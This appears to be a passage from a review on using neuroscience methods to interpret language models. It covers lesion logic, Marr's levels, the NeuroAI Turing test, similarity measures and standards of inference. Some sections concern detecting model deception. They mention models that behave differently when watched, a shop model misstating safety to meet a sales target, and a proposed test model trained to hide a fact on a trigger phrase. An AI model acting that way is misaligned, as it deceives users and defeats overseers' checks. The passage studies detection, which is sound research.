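The most dependable findings don't need an exact location. If a patient has lost most language but can still calculate, the two abilities can't depend on all the same tissue. A 16 mm error in the map doesn't affect that conclusion, and neither does the influence of blood vessels on where damage occurs. The conclusion is stronger when other patients show the reverse pattern, because otherwise the lost ability might just be the harder one. But it doesn't establish what the tissue does. Although it was wrong to call any transistor on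 the chip a "Donkey Kong transistor," Donkey Kong and Space Invaders did depend on partly different transistors.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts the case of H.M., a patient who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and nearby tissue. Because surgery caused the damage, it didn't follow an artery. But damage elsewhere can also cause amnesia, so the case supports the claim that this tissue is necessary for forming new memories, not that memory resides there alone.

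| Finding | Secure enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language can fail while calculation and reasoning survive | Yes | Needs no exact location, and brain imaging agrees |
| Language depends heavily on left frontal and temporal areas | Yes | Large effects, and areas much bigger than the typical mapping error |
| Forming new memories requires the hippocampus and nearby tissue | Yes | Surgical damage with a severe effect |
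| Errors of meaning and of sound come from different streams | As a broad contrast | Boundaries and single regions are uncertain |
| A particular small region causes a particular type of error | Usually not | Neighbouring tissue dies with it |
| Language moves to particular new areas after a stroke | No | Studies disagree |
| Scans of a few dozen people explain differences in ability | No | Real correlations are tiny |

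Han and colleagues' comparison of 46 tasks relies mainly on the first row, at least for tasks that neuroscientists have studied directly. The test that Fridriksson and colleagues propose for a model's middle layers relies on the fourth row, and BLUM's scores for 24 regions require more precision than that row provides.

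## Proposals for one framework across neuroscience and machine learning

Researchers who compare models with brains mostly choose their own rules, which makes their results hard to combine. Since 2024, several groups have proposed common rules. Some proposals borrow only methods from neuroscience, so they don't depend on the disputed premise that language models are organised like brains. Others use similarity to a brain as the standard.

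### Three levels of explanation

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests studying models at three levels that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for the brain. It uses a cash register to illustrate the levels.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It adds prices | It completes sentences grammatically |
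| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It adds digits from the right and carries | It finds the subject, checks whether it is plural, then picks the verb |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | Certain units track whether the subject is plural |

A person adding 89 and 12 in decimal adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1. An electronic register adds the same numbers in binary, as 1011001 and 1100. Both get the same sum, 101 in decimal, so they match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic and implementation levels. A brain and a model can also match at only one level, so researchers should say which level their claim concerns.

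He et al. apply the scheme to deception. A researcher would first define what counts as deception in a model, then vary the prompts and training data to learn when it happens. Next, the researcher would look for layers whose activity separates deceptive from honest answers, and check whether every case follows the same path. The last step would be to search for the units that track the truth, the intention to mislead and the user's beliefs. He et al. think that interpretability researchers have mostly worked on this last step and neglected the first.

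They also suggest using encoding models in a new way, to predict a layer's activity from the features that researchers have already identified in it. If those features predicted 60% of the variance, the other 40% would still need an explanation.

Some neuroscientists disagree that behaviour should come first. György Buzsáki argues that everyday psychological terms such as "memory" can mislead, and that researchers should start with what neurons do. The term "deception" could mislead in the same way, because it might cover several unrelated processes in a model.

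### A procedure for testing one explanation

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) turn Marr's levels into a procedure. They illustrate it with factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is".

1. Define the task exactly. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The input lacks the attribute, and the output is the complete fact.
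2. Propose an algorithm. One candidate scores attributes by how well they fit the subject and the relation, combines the scores and picks the highest.
3. Name the basic operation that the algorithm needs. Here it is a memory in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a "value" supplies the associated information.
4. Say which parts of the model perform the operation and what an experiment should find. If the feed-forward steps in the middle layers hold these memories, some of their keys should respond to "France", and the matching values should make French attributes more likely.

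A simplified version with invented scores shows how such an algorithm leads to predictions.

| Attribute | Fit with "France" | Fit with "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Euro | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model should output "Paris". If a researcher disrupts the scores for the subject, "Rome" becomes as likely as "Paris", so the model should output wrong capitals. Disrupting the scores for the relation should instead produce other facts about France. If both interventions produced the same mixture of errors, that would be evidence against the proposed algorithm.

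Vilas and colleagues want such tests to be severe, meaning that a false explanation would probably fail them. In the odds formula, a severe test has a low chance of a match when the claim is false. They recommend comparing the explanation with rival mechanisms and with untrained models, and trying the method on a system whose design is known. A good explanation should also cover failures. For example, a model that never learned a fact should fail differently from one that learned it but received a badly worded question.

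They draw these lessons from neuroscience's difficulties. Researchers knew which regions process speech long before they understood what each one contributes, and they made progress once they had hypotheses about the steps involved, such as the two-stream account that BLUM relies on. Similarly, locating the layers that carry a fact in a GPT model did not tell researchers how to edit that fact effectively.

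The procedure is hardest to follow where interpretability would be most useful. He and colleagues point out that people usually train a neural network for a task because nobody has an algorithm for it, so researchers may have no good candidate algorithm for the second step.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can distinguish its behaviour from a human's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

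Let M be a measure of the distance between two systems' responses to the same stimuli. A researcher calculates two sets of distances:

D(brains) = M(brain i, brain j) for every pair of different people

D(model) = M(model, brain i) for every person

The model passes at significance level α if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets (p ≥ α) and the model's distances are not systematically larger, for example on average. A model of a whole person would also have to pass on behaviour, but researchers can also test a model of a single brain region.

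Suppose researchers compare two models with four people.

| Comparison | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Model A to each person | 0.33, 0.36, 0.39, 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Model B to each person | 0.48, 0.50, 0.55, 0.59 | 0.53 |

A rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values, gives p = 0.76 for model A and p = 0.01 for model B. At α = 0.05, model A passes and model B fails, even though the averages are nearly equal.

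With only three people, each set would contain three distances. All of model B's distances would still be larger, but that is the most extreme of 20 possible arrangements in one direction, so the two-sided p-value would be 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. No model could get a lower p-value, so every model would meet the first condition, however little it resembled a brain. A model could fail only the second condition, for which Feather and colleagues let researchers choose the statistic.

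A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are alike. A stricter version would set a limit in advance, such as an extra distance of 0.05, and pass a model only if the confidence interval for its extra distance stayed below that limit. The six distances between people are also not independent, because each of the four people appears in three of them, and the calculation should account for this.

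Noise is another problem, because unreliable recordings make people look less alike and so make the test easier to pass. When the measure is a correlation, Feather and colleagues adjust it:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of the responses)

A measured correlation of 0.40 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 becomes 0.63. Researchers correct the comparisons between people in the same way.

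Feather and colleagues report that, in some recordings from monkeys and mice, vision models match an animal's brain responses about 90% as well as another animal's responses do. For hearing and language, models had not yet matched people's brain responses as well as people's responses match each other.

The test also judges a whole set of activity, so a model could pass even if a researcher has mislabeled one of its units. Feather and colleagues' suggestion that mechanisms should reappear across individuals is more directly useful for AI safety. With language models, the individuals could be copies trained from different random starting points, and comparing them would help expose accidental findings. But an investigator who wants to know why one particular model misbehaved also needs to find the quirks unique to that model.

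### How the measure changes the verdict

The choice of similarity measure, M, strongly affects the result of the NeuroAI Turing Test. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between people in almost every visual region. This did not happen with representational similarity analysis. The standard for models also depended on which human data served as the reference, because an average of nine people's scans predicted the tenth person's scans much better than any single person's did.

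Höfling and colleagues therefore added a test of how each region relates to the others. Suppose one person's first visual area predicts the same area in other people with a score of 0.8 and a higher visual area at 0.3. A model layer that scores 0.8 on both predicts the first area as well as a brain does, but it doesn't reproduce the difference between the two scores. Every model did worse than brains on this test. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video, had the highest overall scores but reproduced the pattern of differences poorly for most regions.

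A principled way to choose a measure would be to try it on brains first. Thobani and colleagues ask whether a measure finds the same area similar across animals while keeping different areas apart. They score it as follows:

specificity = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the average distance between recordings of the same area, and b is the average distance between recordings of different areas. Three invented measures show the trade-off.

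| Measure | a | b | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Moderately flexible | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Very flexible | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Thobani and colleagues also found that, in simulated networks, both extremes did worse than a mapping that accounted for the units' activation function. Their method could help the field settle on a measure, though the best choice may differ between brain regions and recording methods.

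Jia tried a similar check by treating brain activity as if it came from a model. In one dataset, activity from one recording session passed as a match for another session on all nine summaries of the results. In another dataset, one person's activity failed to match another person's on all nine. Because human brain activity can fail this check, a language model's failure is weak evidence that it works differently from people.

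It is still unclear why anyone should expect a model to pass. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) examines why the layers of many models match brain areas in anatomical order. One possible answer is that harder tasks allow fewer solutions, so systems that do them well should become more alike. This would support using the brain as a reference. But Höfling and colleagues point to evidence that similarity to the brain no longer rises with performance in vision models, which suggests that the newest models may have different solutions.

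### Which results support which claims

Researchers could still conclude too much from a shared measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several steps between seeing something inside a system and explaining how the system works.

| Result | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or scan detects information | The information is present | Whether the system uses it |
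| Changing the information alters behaviour | The system depends on it | What the part does with it |
| Several interventions have the effects that a proposed role predicts | The part has that role | How it works with other parts |
| Combined interventions separate rival accounts of how parts interact | The parts are organised in that way | Whether other models are too |
| The account holds in retrained and larger models | It is not a quirk of one model | Whether it holds outside the models |

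Experiments on songbirds show why the second result doesn't establish a part's role. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing gets worse at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerates what the region does. A newly damaged language model is more like a finch whose brain region has just been silenced, though the model's later parts can partly compensate for missing attention heads straight away.

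Combined interventions helped to explain how mice prepare a movement. Before the movement, a region of motor cortex becomes active on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side could have suggested that that side was dispensable. Together, the experiments showed that each side can restore the other's activity.

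Hu and colleagues also treat the choice between units, features and larger patterns of activity as a hypothesis to test. For example, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders, the individual features may vary while the broader set of directions they cover stays much the same. An explanation based on that set would be more stable than one based on a single feature.

If a model appears to reveal something about the outside world, they treat it as a hypothesis that needs independent evidence. The same caution should apply in the opposite direction. Knowledge of the brain can suggest what to look for in a language model, but experiments on the model have to confirm it is there.

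### Careful study of behaviour

Some interpretability researchers want to explain models in terms of beliefs and intentions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that these states are central to explaining people and will probably be central to explaining AI too. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) replies that current methods for examining a model's internals are too coarse to tell one such state from another.

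One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. A belief should respond to evidence and stay stable across situations, while an acceptance can change with the practical stakes. A probe that separates true from false statements might respond the same way to belief and acceptance.

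Suppose a shop's model tells customers that a heater is safe. A researcher could add reports of fires to the conversation, or raise the model's sales target, and see which changes the answer. If only the sales target changes it, "belief" would be a poor description, whatever the probe indicates. Friedman and Duede list four things to vary in such experiments: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

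They take their argument from a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues, who thought neuroscientists had become too focused on circuits. In one case, researchers first studied fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields by using electrical signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce small, local ones. Experiments with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

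This is a strong case for studying behaviour before looking for its mechanism. But behaviour alone is not enough because, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. They also see a place for internal methods, and those methods could contribute most on this problem.

### Two fields that have traded aims

According to *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, neuroscience and machine learning have partly swapped goals. Neuroscientists traditionally looked for causes, but many now rank models by how well they predict brain recordings. Machine-learning researchers traditionally wanted accurate predictions, but some now search for causal circuits with methods that neuroscientists have used for decades.

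The essay warns that prediction can't replace explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can cause headaches. A computer might use a patient's headaches to predict how well the drug is working, yet curing the headaches would not affect the Parkinson's symptoms. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes a similar failure in AI. Models trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but could not transfer what they had learned to related physics problems.

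*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example involving brain scores. Language models that had processed only text could predict activity in the part of the brain that handles speech sounds. Longer written words usually contain more sounds, so the models could succeed by tracking word length. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict this activity. The group had suspected the problem only because neuroscientists already understand that part of the brain fairly well.

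The exchange of methods also has limits. To find every set of units that can produce a behaviour, a researcher may have to test every combination of units. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 units, but 40 units would have about a trillion combinations. Interventions can also lead researchers to link a function to the wrong part of a network, according to The Transmitter, and machine-learning researchers have been quicker than neuroscientists to recognise such problems.

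The exchange also threatens the independence that makes the brain useful as an outside check. If neuroscientists use language models to decide what a brain region does, the region's agreement with a language model is weaker evidence about how the model works. Toneva proposes going further by training models on brain recordings, which she calls brain-tuning. The tuned models predict brain activity in new people and for new stories, so they may be better tools for studying the brain. But their similarity to the brain is no longer independent evidence about how they work.

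Serre and Pavlick give a more hopeful example of how the fields can help each other. Researchers can add an "antonym" direction to a language model's activity to turn "good" into "bad". If people organise meanings in a similar way, the change in brain activity from "good" to "bad" should resemble the change from "hot" to "cold". This prediction could be wrong, and neuroscientists could test it without fitting any model to the brain data.

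### Shared words and scarce data

The two fields often use the same word for different things. In neuroscience, a decoder predicts what someone saw or heard from their brain activity, like a probe in interpretability research. In machine learning, a decoder is usually the part of a network that produces output. The fields also use different words for the same thing. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts has "mixed selectivity" in neuroscience and is "polysemantic" in interpretability research.

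"Alignment" probably causes the most confusion. In brain comparisons it means similarity between a model and a brain, while in AI safety it means that a model pursues the goals people intend, so a highly "brain-aligned" model could still be dangerous. Jia uses "correspondence" for any reproducible statistical link with the brain and reserves "alignment" for links that pass much stricter tests, which at least separates weak claims from strong ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers to clarify such concepts.

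Access to data is a harder problem. Anyone can download an open language model and damage it thousands of times, but brain recordings are expensive, and patients' scans are medical records that hospitals and universities usually restrict. Shared recordings may also be incomplete. Jia could not run one check of the sound signal on a major dataset because the available files included no audio or video that researchers had permission to use.

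Independent groups could test BLUM without seeing restricted patient records. They could send error profiles, including made-up ones, to the researchers who hold the patients' scans. Those researchers would run the profiles through a fixed procedure and return only the scores.

### The missing reference for deception

Human evidence is strongest for vision and for the broad separation of language from reasoning. It is much weaker for deception, which safety researchers particularly want to detect. He and colleagues report that parts of the prefrontal cortex become active when people deceive, but that neuroscientists still debate whether deception requires these areas. In an experiment, brain stimulation influenced how readily people chose to deceive, which is causal evidence but doesn't show what the stimulated area does.

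Deception also combines several abilities, because a liar has to keep track of the truth, intend to mislead, and predict what the other person will believe. Neuroscience can help most with the last, because researchers have studied in detail how people think about others' beliefs. Even there, the units that a theory of mind localizer finds in a language model may track objects rather than beliefs. For the intention to mislead, researchers have no comparably secure map of the brain to use as a reference.

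Testing interpretability methods on systems whose design is known, as Vilas and colleagues advise, could fill part of this gap. Researchers could train one model to hide a fact whenever a certain phrase appears and another to make the same false statements because it learned the wrong fact. A method that labelled both models deceptive would fail this test, which requires no brain data.
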